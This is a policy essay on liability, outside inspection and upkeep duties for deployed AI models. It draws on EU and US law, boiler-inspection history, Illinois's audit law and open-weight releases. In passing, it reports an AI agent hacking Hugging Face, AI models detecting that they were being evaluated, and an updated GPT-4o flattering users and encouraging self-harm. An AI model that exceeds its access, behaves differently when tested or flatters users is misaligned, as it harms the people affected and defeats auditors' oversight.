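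The directive defines software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

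Liability covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than purely professional property, and the loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If a bank's model wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have to rely on some other law.

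#### Faulty and missing updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect is due to software, including updates, or to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". This applies only if the cause is within the manufacturer's control, which under Article 4(5) includes the ability to supply updates.

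Suppose B shortens the tool's instructions in an update, and the tool begins to miss frail patients. B could not defend itself by showing that the tool was safe when C bought it. If instead C's letters changed and B did not update the tool, a patient could argue that B had failed to supply a necessary update.

B could still point out that a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while B controlled the tool. Countries may restrict this second defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

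The directive makes B liable for injuries caused by a missing update, but it does not require B to issue one. B's incentive to maintain the tool therefore depends on how likely B thinks a successful claim is.

#### Suppliers and modifiers

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. If the overlooked text came from a flaw in A's model, a patient could claim from A, B or both. Either company might have to pay the full amount and then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A would escape liability if it proved that the defect was attributable to the design of B's tool, and it could point to B's fine-tuning to support that argument.

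If a nurse at hospital C had also missed the urgent case, Article 13 would stop B from using that mistake to reduce the compensation it owed the patient. The directive does not make C liable for merely using the tool, but the patient could still sue C for negligence under national law.

C could count as a manufacturer if it altered the tool. Article 8(2) gives that status to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The directive uses the definition of "substantial" in product safety law where there is one. Otherwise, it uses a test much like the Blue Guide's, which covers unforeseen changes that make a product more hazardous. The modifier is not liable for a defect in a part that the change did not affect.

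But if B had authorised the change, it would remain within B's control. A cautious supplier might therefore refuse to authorise changes, including some that would make the tool safer for older patients.

#### Where the directive stands

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

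People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient may have to rely on the old law until Austria implements the new directive. The 1985 directive will also continue to govern products that were already on the market when the new rules took effect, including any copy of the triage tool that B sold in November 2026.

The Commission had planned a second directive specifically on AI liability. Teichmann explains that it would have presumed that a provider's conduct had caused a victim's harm if the provider had broken an AI Act rule designed to prevent that kind of harm. Teichmann treats the proposal as pending, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

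*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

Supporters of new rules can point to a gap in the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons and so would not help Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agent hacked. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says some members of parliament see gaps in the law that leave the public and European businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

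### Warnings and recalls in American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, published in 1998. It binds a state's courts only if that state adopts it.

Section 10 makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned. That is so when all four of these conditions hold:

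- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify those it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The seller can communicate a warning effectively, and the recipients can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving a warning.

These conditions suit a hosted model fairly well. D has an account for every customer and can email them all the same day, whereas a toaster manufacturer may not know who owns its toasters. A may know only B and D, but B knows which hospitals use its tool. C can act on a warning by going back to sorting letters by hand. The first condition is probably the most open to dispute, because a company that does little monitoring can claim that it had no reason to know of the risk.

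Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after a government directive specifically requires the recall or after it voluntarily begins one. A company can therefore usually avoid liability under this section by never starting a recall. It may still be liable if the product was defective when sold, but the section gives it little reason to repair a product that became dangerous later.

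Claimants must often first establish that an AI model is a product, since the Restatement's definition centres on tangible goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over her son's suicide against the company behind a chatbot app. The claims could cover defects in the app but not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, a role roughly like A's. The ruling did not decide whether either company was liable.

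Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not determine how these defendants should divide the damages among themselves. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators proposed in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems.

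### Bargaining with a large supplier

The shared view depends on the companies being able to negotiate sensible terms. B might be able to do this with a developer of its own size, but a large developer usually offers thousands of customers the same terms. OpenAI's March 2023 terms of use, for example, capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

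Suppose B pays A €100,000 a year under a similar cap, and a flaw in A's model injures patients whose claims total €2 million. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive prevents either company from using a contract to limit what it owes the patients. But if the patients claimed from B, and national law upheld the cap, B could recover only €100,000 from A. B would bear 95% of the cost of a flaw it did not create, and A would have less reason to look for further flaws.

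The directive addresses one such imbalance, that between a small supplier and a powerful customer. It confirms that a manufacturer may agree to give up its claim against a supplier of defective software if the supplier was a small or very small business when the software went on the market. B is in the opposite position, as a small customer of a powerful supplier, and the directive leaves its claim against A to national law.

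In March 2026, KIBV (2026), an association of AI companies, asked EU lawmakers to stop companies from using contracts to shift compliance duties onto smaller providers. The final text of Article 25(4) requires the companies to have an agreement but does not prohibit one-sided terms on who pays when something goes wrong.

Competition may help a little. Schnurr expects providers of high-risk systems to favour suppliers that support their compliance, and B could choose a developer that promises notice of every update. But Schnurr concedes that differences in power and information may prevent companies from settling everything by agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may break down during a serious incident, when it is most needed. For those cases, Schnurr suggests official guidance and perhaps mechanisms beyond contracts.

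A legislature could go further and make some terms compulsory. New York already restricts elevator contractors' terms, and the restriction affected Otis in *Rogers*. A similar rule for AI might prevent A from capping its liability for harm caused by an update it released without testing or notice. A would probably charge more, but B would at least know what it was paying for.

### Whether liability arrives too late

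Liability can prevent an injury only if companies expect to pay for it. In the numerical example, the overlooked text causes €5 million of harm a year, and repairing it costs €600,000. If B had to pay for all the harm, it would make the repair at once. But if only a tenth of the harm led to successful claims, B would expect to pay €500,000 a year, and a manager interested only in this year's budget would not make the repair.

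A tenth may be too high, since a patient rarely learns what grade the tool gave her letter. The directive does make it easier to prove a claim. Once a patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules help only a patient who already suspects the tool.

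The evidence may also disappear before she sues. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but it may be free to delete the automatic logs after six months. B might then have a full description of the tool but no record of how it graded her letter.

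Courts move slowly compared with the AI industry. Adele Rogers waited about three years for New York's highest court to settle who would pay for her accident, and a supplier like DeepSeek may replace its model several times in that period. A judgment about one release could still influence how a company maintained later ones, but it would come too late for most people who had relied on the faulty version.

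Regulation can require a company to act sooner. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform deployers. This duty is much broader than the one in section 11 of the Restatement, and it applies even if nobody has been injured. But it depends on B recognising that its own product has become unsafe, and B loses money by admitting it.

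## The view that outside inspectors should check upkeep, and the pressure vessel precedent

Every arrangement so far leaves a company to judge its own maintenance. B decides whether its triage tool has become unsafe, and hospital C decides whether its own checks are good enough. People who favour outside inspection agree that the law should name a responsible company, but they also want an independent inspector to check that company's work.

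An outside inspector might catch two kinds of maintenance failure that a company is unlikely to report. The company may skip the work to save money, or it may do the work conscientiously and miss the fault. Fines discourage skipping, but they do little when a company sincerely believes its tool works.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on an AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, discusses the worry that developers who assess their own risks will comply only superficially. Facebook repeatedly assured regulators that it protected privacy, yet failed to prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which affected 87 million users. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before release but still missed many capabilities that emerged later.

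### Steam boilers, insurers and public codes

When a steam boiler bursts, much of the hot water inside turns to steam almost at once. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance, mentions boilers that flew half a mile. In the 1850s an American boiler exploded almost every four days, according to the company history of HSB, founded in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Many people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. The worst, on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana in 1865, killed more than 1,800 people, although Congress had passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852.

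Fitch traces insurers' inspection of boilers to England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not insure them. In 1859 another company combined inspection with an insurance policy, and Hartford brought the combination to the United States. An early customer with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. By 1916, insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. Fitch thought this was money well spent, since a manufacturer gains more from avoiding an explosion than from a payment after one.

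Public rules came later. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a safety engineer in California's pressure vessel unit, reports that boiler accidents still killed 400 to 500 Americans a year in the early 1900s. Massachusetts wrote the first state code and other states followed with their own, so manufacturers had to satisfy different rules in each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which also publishes the elevator code, then wrote a common code for boilers.

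California adopted that code in safety orders that took effect in 1917. The state did not inspect boilers that an insurance company already inspected, but the insurer's inspectors needed a state certificate. The insurer also had to report cancelled policies, so the state could find out when a boiler had lost its inspector. Western manufacturers had feared that the common code would let eastern firms take over the market. But according to Cook, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the ten years before, at 30% lower cost.

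Cook also gives Hartford's totals for 1866 to 1920. Its inspectors made 3,832,669 internal inspections and found 5,492,424 defects, of which they considered 603,683 dangerous. They condemned 29,978 boilers, about one for every 128 internal inspections.

These figures come from *The Locomotive*, Hartford's own magazine. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed one of the company's early monthly tallies, in which inspectors condemned four boilers as beyond repair. Fitch reproduces the magazine's figures for 1906 to 1915, when 184,240 of 1,685,920 defects (11%) were dangerous. The share was the same over the longer period, so the counts are at least consistent, but they all come from a company that made its money by selling inspections.

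The totals also count defects rather than boilers, so one neglected boiler could add several every year. Nearly two fifths of the defects in 1915 were sediment or scale, the mineral crust that hard water leaves behind. Hartford's inspectors clearly found many faults that owners had left in place, but nobody can tell from the counts how many would have caused an explosion.

### How Britain's rules work

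Britain regulates boilers, compressed air tanks and similar equipment at work under *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*. Designers, manufacturers and suppliers must make the equipment properly and provide the information needed to examine and maintain it. Once a system is installed, most continuing duties belong to its user, meaning the employer who controls its operation.

When several companies are involved, the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety of pressure systems* (2014) suggests identifying the user by asking who decides when to turn the plant on or off, who controls access to it, who is responsible for its controls and who runs it from day to day. A contractor who works the switch on the owner's instructions is not the user. By that test C looks like the user of the triage tool, although the tool runs on D's servers. The regulations also allow a company that leases out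 a pressure system to agree in writing to take over its examination, operation, maintenance and records, and a similar arrangement might suit a small clinic.

Before running the system, the user must establish its safe operating limits and have a written scheme of examination. The scheme lists the safety devices and the parts in which a defect could be dangerous, and specifies how and how often someone must examine them. A "competent person", usually an organisation with the right expertise, must write the scheme or certify it as suitable. A competent person must also review it at intervals in case the conditions of use have changed.

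The competent person then carries out each examination and sends the user a written report within 28 days, or sooner if a repair is due before then. The report describes the condition of the parts, sets a deadline for any necessary repairs, and gives a date after which nobody may operate the system without another examination. The user can postpone that date only once, and only if the competent person agrees in writing, the delay causes no danger, and the user notifies the authorities.

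If the competent person finds an imminent danger, they must immediately give the user a written report, and the user must not operate the affected part until someone has fixed it. The competent person must also send the report to the authorities within 14 days, so the authorities learn of the danger even if the user ignores the report.

Under a similar rule, B's tool would have to stop being used if everybody did nothing. At present, a model normally stays in use until somebody objects, and Article 20 of the AI Act requires B to act only once it recognises that its product breaks the rules. The British scheme requires the user to stop a boiler on a known date unless a competent person has examined it again, even if the user is sure that it is fine.

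The Health and Safety Executive's *Introduction to pressure equipment* warns users that the examination does not replace maintenance, and the regulations separately require them to keep the system in good repair. When a system passes to a new user, the old user must hand over the reports and other records. Hospital C would benefit from a similar rule if it replaced B with another supplier.

In Britain, a large company can use its own inspection department instead of an outside inspector, provided its inspectors are suitably independent of the people who run the plant. The Health and Safety Executive's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* adds that the inspectors must have enough authority to stop the equipment. Official accreditation is voluntary, though the Executive recommends it for inspectors of major systems.

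### Commissioned inspectors and authorised repairs

In the United States and Canada, the officials in charge of boiler safety in states, provinces and some cities belong to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Its *Rules for Commissioned Inspectors* (2024) provide for two commissions, one for inspecting vessels during manufacture and one for inspecting them in service. Inspectors must pass examinations, keep a diary of their work and follow a code of ethics on conflicts of interest.

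Many of these inspectors work for insurers. The Maryland Department of Labor lists Chubb, CNA and Factory Mutual among its inspection agencies. *UFC 3-430-07*, a US military manual, says a commissioned inspector may also work for a state or a large city. But a commission does not guarantee good inspections. The manual warns that contractors' ability to provide adequate inspections "can be highly variable" and makes the Navy's contracting officers responsible for checking it.

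States also control repairs. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Repairs and alterations*, an owner must notify an inspector before any repair to get advice on how to do it. Only a company with the National Board's "R" certificate may do the repair, and it must follow the National Board Inspection Code. The inspector, or the agency that authorised the work, must then accept the result. Alterations also need a certified company. The company doing the repair or alteration reports the work to the state's chief inspector, except for routine repairs and certain minor welds.

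If similar rules applied to AI, B would need an inspector's approval before it gave hospitals a retrained model. That would delay good repairs, so regulators would need to exempt routine changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions. They would also have to decide in advance whether C could return to an earlier version without waiting for approval.

The National Board's incident report form, *NB 181 Rev 2* (2018), includes a question about whether there was evidence of undocumented repairs. An investigator of an AI accident would do well to ask the same question about silent updates.

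### What the accident records can show

Boilers and pressure vessels now kill far fewer Americans than boilers alone did in the early 1900s. ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports*, a reprint of a National Board article, gives 127 deaths in North America between 1992 and 2001, or about 13 a year. Inspection probably explains some of the decline, but manufacturers also improved boiler design and controls, and electric motors replaced many steam engines. The old and new figures may also cover different equipment.

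The National Board makes a less convincing argument for inspection in *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997), where it infers that inspection programmes prevent accidents because violations "far outnumber" incidents. By that reasoning, an inspector who recorded hundreds of trivial violations would seem more effective than one who found three cracked boilers. In the same article, the Board welcomed a 20% fall in incidents in 1996, from 2,612 to 2,087, but by 2000 the number had risen to 2,686, the highest of the decade.

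Neither article states how many vessels were in use or compares inspected vessels with uninspected ones. FMLink's *Boiler and pressure vessel injuries increase sharply, says report* states that the data came from public authorities and insurers, who may not hear about every accident at sites they never visit.

The National Board attributes 83% of the 23,338 accidents in those ten years to human oversight or lack of knowledge. An inspector who visits once a year can find a botched repair, but can't stop an operator from letting the water run low a month later. Because the reports use a single category for "operator error or poor maintenance", we can't tell from them how many accidents better upkeep would have prevented.

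Fitch offers a rough before-and-after comparison for locomotive boilers, which railway companies mostly left uninsured and which had an exceptionally bad record. A few years before Fitch wrote, a federal commission took control of their design, construction and inspection, and statistics for the latest year or two seemed to show noticeably fewer explosions. But Fitch gives no numbers for the decrease, and changes in design or construction could also explain it. Fitch also reports that losses on insured boilers decline with inspection. Insurers had good reason to measure this carefully, although owners who bought insurance may already have been more careful.

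Even good inspectors missed faults. In 1897 American Machinist reported an explosion that killed a Hartford inspector whom the writer knew to be thorough. It quoted an opinion that nobody could have found the crack without cutting the boiler to pieces.

Some old boilers had overlapping seams that hid cracks from inspectors, so states sensibly required a larger safety factor, which is the bursting pressure divided by the pressure at which the boiler may run. In 1917 California set it at 4.5 for the first ten years and raised it in stages to 5.5 after twenty. A boiler that would burst at 450 pounds per square inch could run at 100 pounds when new, but at only about 82 pounds after twenty years.

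### What an inspector would examine in a model

Corrosion thins a boiler's metal, so an inspector can measure the wall, compare it with the previous measurement and estimate how many years it has left. Nobody has a comparable way to predict how quickly a triage tool will lose accuracy. A boiler also carries a plate with its details and is usually the same boiler the last inspector saw. But D could replace C's model the evening after an inspection, and the report would then describe a tool C no longer used.

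Annual inspections would be far too infrequent for some models. An inspector visiting once a year would have seen at most two of the ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat". An inspector would need to examine B's tool before any change likely to affect its grades, and also at regular intervals in case the patients had changed while the tool stayed the same. These examinations would be worth little unless the inspector could confirm that D was serving the version under examination, which is difficult from outside.

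The inspector should have access to more than test letters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs miss problems that they could find with access to its parameters and documentation. At B, the inspector would also want the record of changes, complaints from other hospitals and the results of tests that B never published.

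Preparing the test letters would take some work. Suppose the tool used to misjudge 10% of letters about patients over 80 and now misjudges 20%. If C's set of 200 letters includes 30 about such patients, the expected number of mistakes has risen from three to six. But an unchanged tool would make six or more mistakes about 7% of the time, so six mistakes would be weak evidence of a decline. With 300 letters about patients over 80, the expected number would rise from 30 to 60, and 60 mistakes would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If two specialists each spent five minutes on every letter, agreeing the correct grades for all 300 would take 50 hours of their combined time.

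The inspector would have to keep these letters secret, because B could otherwise train its model on them. Some AI models have detected that they were being evaluated, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors pressure-test a boiler. People could also dispute the pass mark. The rheumatologists in Roberts's triage test often disagreed about the right grade, so two honest inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same tool.

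The two American commissions suggest a way to divide this work. One inspector could examine each new version at B before release, so that all 300 hospitals shared the cost of those 50 hours. Another could check how the tool performed on C's own patients. If neither could rule out a hidden fault, regulators could require a wider safety margin, much as California did for old seams. For example, a nurse might have to read every letter about a patient over 80, whatever grade the tool gave it.

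### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has gone further towards outside inspection of AI than any other American state. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and unlike the California and New York laws, it requires annual independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they respond to critical incidents and decide whether a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The duty to hire an auditor begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

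The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the review to take place on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any important deviations and the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Britain requires less openness for boilers, since the authorities receive an examiner's report only if there is imminent danger.

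Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as moving companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement on self-reporting, but a company can follow its processes and still have a faulty model.

The British rules are stricter than the Illinois law about the plan being checked, because a competent person must certify that a boiler's examination scheme is suitable for preventing danger. In Illinois, the developer writes the framework, and the auditor checks whether it covers the required topics and whether the developer follows it. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities are sensible.

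An Illinois auditor can't stop a model either. If a report is damning, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the model stays in service in the meantime. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. If A is large enough, an auditor will visit every year but will have no reason to ask about referral letters.

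It is unclear who will do these audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist yet for AI model safety. Hartford's inspectors had been examining boilers for almost half a century before the engineers' society published its code.

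### Who pays the inspector

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules are useful, but an auditor who wants the same work next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the law does not require developers to change auditors.

There is good experimental evidence that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had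 others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. Pollution auditors also take readings that others can repeat. A judgement about a model's safety would be harder to recheck, which probably makes independence more important for AI auditors.

Boiler insurance deals with the temptation differently. Hartford employed the inspectors and lost money if an insured boiler exploded, so it had a reason to find cracks even if the customer preferred not to know about them. But it had to resist cutting inspection costs. Fitch warned that an insurer that saved much on inspection risked a proportionally larger rise in its losses.

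Some companies are trying to do the same for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Other insurers have become more wary. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

An insurer's inspectors will probably look hard only for faults that cost the insurer money. A boiler explosion almost always leads to a claim, but patients seldom learn that a grade was wrong, so an insurer that covered B against lawsuits could profitably ignore wrong grades. The insurer would look harder if the law required B to compensate patients whom an audit identified as wrongly graded, whether or not they had sued.

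AI insurers also face losses that occur together. In 1894, 36 boilers exploded at the same time at a plant in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, which Fitch calls a remarkable calamity. Simultaneous failure would be ordinary for a model used in 300 hospitals, because one bad update reaches them all. An insurer could limit its exposure by covering only a few customers of each developer, but then it would have fewer hospitals in which to notice a pattern of failures.

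A state could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the auditors itself. Illinois already charges large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering its law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign an auditor to each developer, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

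## Whether publishers of open-weight models owe continuing duties

A's model runs on servers that a known company controls, so an auditor can examine it and host D can switch it off. If A had instead put the model's parameters on a public website, firm B could still download them and build its triage tool, and hospital C could use the tool, but A might never hear of B or C.

Developers call such a release open-weight ("weights" are parameters). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places it between models that outsiders can reach only through an API and fully open models, whose makers also publish their data and code and allow any use. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, so B receives the trained weights but not the training data it might need to trace a fault.

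### What publication takes away

A company that hosts its own model can undo a mistake for every customer at once. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing existing copies.

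The publisher also receives none of the requests people send to the model, so it cannot watch for misuse, check who the users are or close an abusive account. It can supply a safety filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out. It cannot control fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to.

Hospital C might welcome some of this. If C runs the model on its own server, A cannot replace it overnight the way DeepSeek replaced the models behind "deepseek-chat". C can go on using the version it tested even if A doubles its prices or goes bankrupt. C doesn't get this stability if D serves the model, because D can still change the model's numerical precision.

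### Downloads and derived models

It is hard to find out how many copies of open-weight models are in use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of them. In August, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion downloads in six months. The two figures aren't comparable because Alibaba may have included websites and kinds of model that Lambert and Brand left out.

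Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever someone requests a model's files, so a test program that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads the model once and offers it to 50,000 employees adds only one.

The figures for derived models also vary. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived if somebody made it by further training, quantising or merging another model's weights. Constellation Research quotes an August report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. By Hugging Face's count, people add 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, so a complete list would be missing about 6,000 after a month.

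A publisher that wanted to warn the makers of derived models could start with the small minority whose models are downloaded most. According to theCUBE Research, there were 2.96 million public model repositories (pages that each hold one model's files) in August 2026, and 1.5% of them, or about 44,000 across all publishers, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. But B sells its triage tool privately, so the tool would probably not appear in these counts.

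### How often a correction spreads

Nobody appears to have measured how often derived models adopt a corrected version of the model they came from. The nearest evidence concerns a security fault in an older file format, which can hide instructions that run on a user's computer when it loads the model. A newer format, SafeTensors, prevents this. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined a popular text classifier that a security scanner had flagged for this fault, and found that four of the 24 models derived from it had switched to SafeTensors.

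One classifier is a very small sample. Converting a file is also much easier than retraining a model, so fewer makers might adopt corrected weights. But a company would presumably act faster if a fault were hurting its customers.

Developers of ordinary applications also seem to rarely change their models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) compared 2,814 pairs of successive releases from 310 open-source projects. Developers changed which models they used in 14.4% of the pairs and changed their software libraries in 38.1%. Nearly nine tenths of the model changes were additions, and only 3% replaced one model with another. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the library figure includes updates to new versions and the model figure does not. An application that fetches its model by name can also receive new weights without any change to its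 code.

Firm B has another reason to delay. Fine-tuners often store their changes as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to work with one base model. *ReLoRA* (2026) points out that downstream firms currently bear the full cost of retraining their adapters each time the base model is updated.

They could keep the old adapter instead, but *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personalised models for phones, found that copying old adapters onto a refreshed Qwen model reduced accuracy by 7.2 points and made 23% of the previously right answers wrong. A better method, which trained the new model to reproduce the old one's behaviour, left overall accuracy almost unchanged but still made 13% of the previously right answers wrong. If B's tool behaved similarly, C would have about as many wrong grades as before, but some would belong to different patients. B might reasonably skip a correction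 for a minor fault.

### The case for ending duties at release

People who think A's duties should end at publication can cite the principles of control and foreseeability. A cannot stop B from training the model on bad data, or C from dismissing the nurses who check the model's grades. A duty to keep every copy safe would make A responsible for events it can neither see nor prevent. The duty would also have no obvious end, since a downloaded file can last for decades.

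Openness lets other people maintain the model. Casper and colleagues note that when DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could study the safety of a system close to the frontier. C could hire an engineer to examine the base model's parameters, and if B also handed over the weights of its tool, another firm could maintain it. In this respect, an open model is much more like an elevator than a closed model is. People who never use open models can benefit too, because developers of closed models frequently adopt techniques that others developed on open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

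Open models also offer independence from suppliers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* links their success partly to lower costs and to a desire for more control over how people design and use AI. Permanent duties might end some of these benefits. About 85.6% of public models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research, and many of their publishers would probably stop sharing models if they had to support them forever.

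This seems a good argument against making A monitor and repair every copy, but a much weaker one against making it warn people. After publishing, A no longer controls the copies, but it still knows about the model and may learn more from researchers or from running it on its own service. Posting a warning takes little effort. A's reason for publishing also matters. Rai describes how Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud platform, and how each new set of derived models draws in new users. A company that profits from a model's popularity has a weaker excuse for not warning people than a student who uploaded a class project.

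### The case for more care before release and warnings after it

Supporters of stronger duties argue instead that because A has lost control and cannot recall a mistake, it should try harder to avoid one.

Suppose 1,000 firms use A's model, and a fault injures two people a year at each firm. If A hosts the model and fixes the fault after a month, it injures about 170 people. If A has published the weights and 400 firms never install the fix, the fault keeps injuring 800 people a year. A test that would have caught the fault before release would therefore prevent far more injuries in the second case.

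Casper and colleagues describe several precautions. In a staged release, the developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses, then publishes the weights. The developer can also test how dangerous the model becomes when someone fine-tunes it for harm, and can remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. One such filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

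The evidence on removing training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that it works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. People can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so a publisher can only make this harder. A staged release requires the publisher to pay to host the model for a while, and it achieves less if a rival has already published an equally capable model.

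How much a publisher can do after release depends largely on whether the fault causes accidents or enables misuse. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who use them this way will not install a correction that stops them, and a public warning might help others identify which version to look for. Protection against such users therefore depends almost entirely on what the publisher did before release.

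B and C, by contrast, want their tool to work, so they would probably install a correction for a serious fault if they heard about it and could afford the retraining. Precautions by A would do little for C's older patients, because A probably wouldn't have thought to test how its model ranked referral letters. A later warning about the weakness behind the bad grades could help those patients a lot.

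### The case for hosts, repositories and commercial deployers

On another view, the continuing duties fall on companies that still control copies of the model or the places where people get them. D can replace a faulty model within hours. B and C chose the model for a particular purpose and make or save money with it. These companies could owe much the same duties whether the base model was open or closed.

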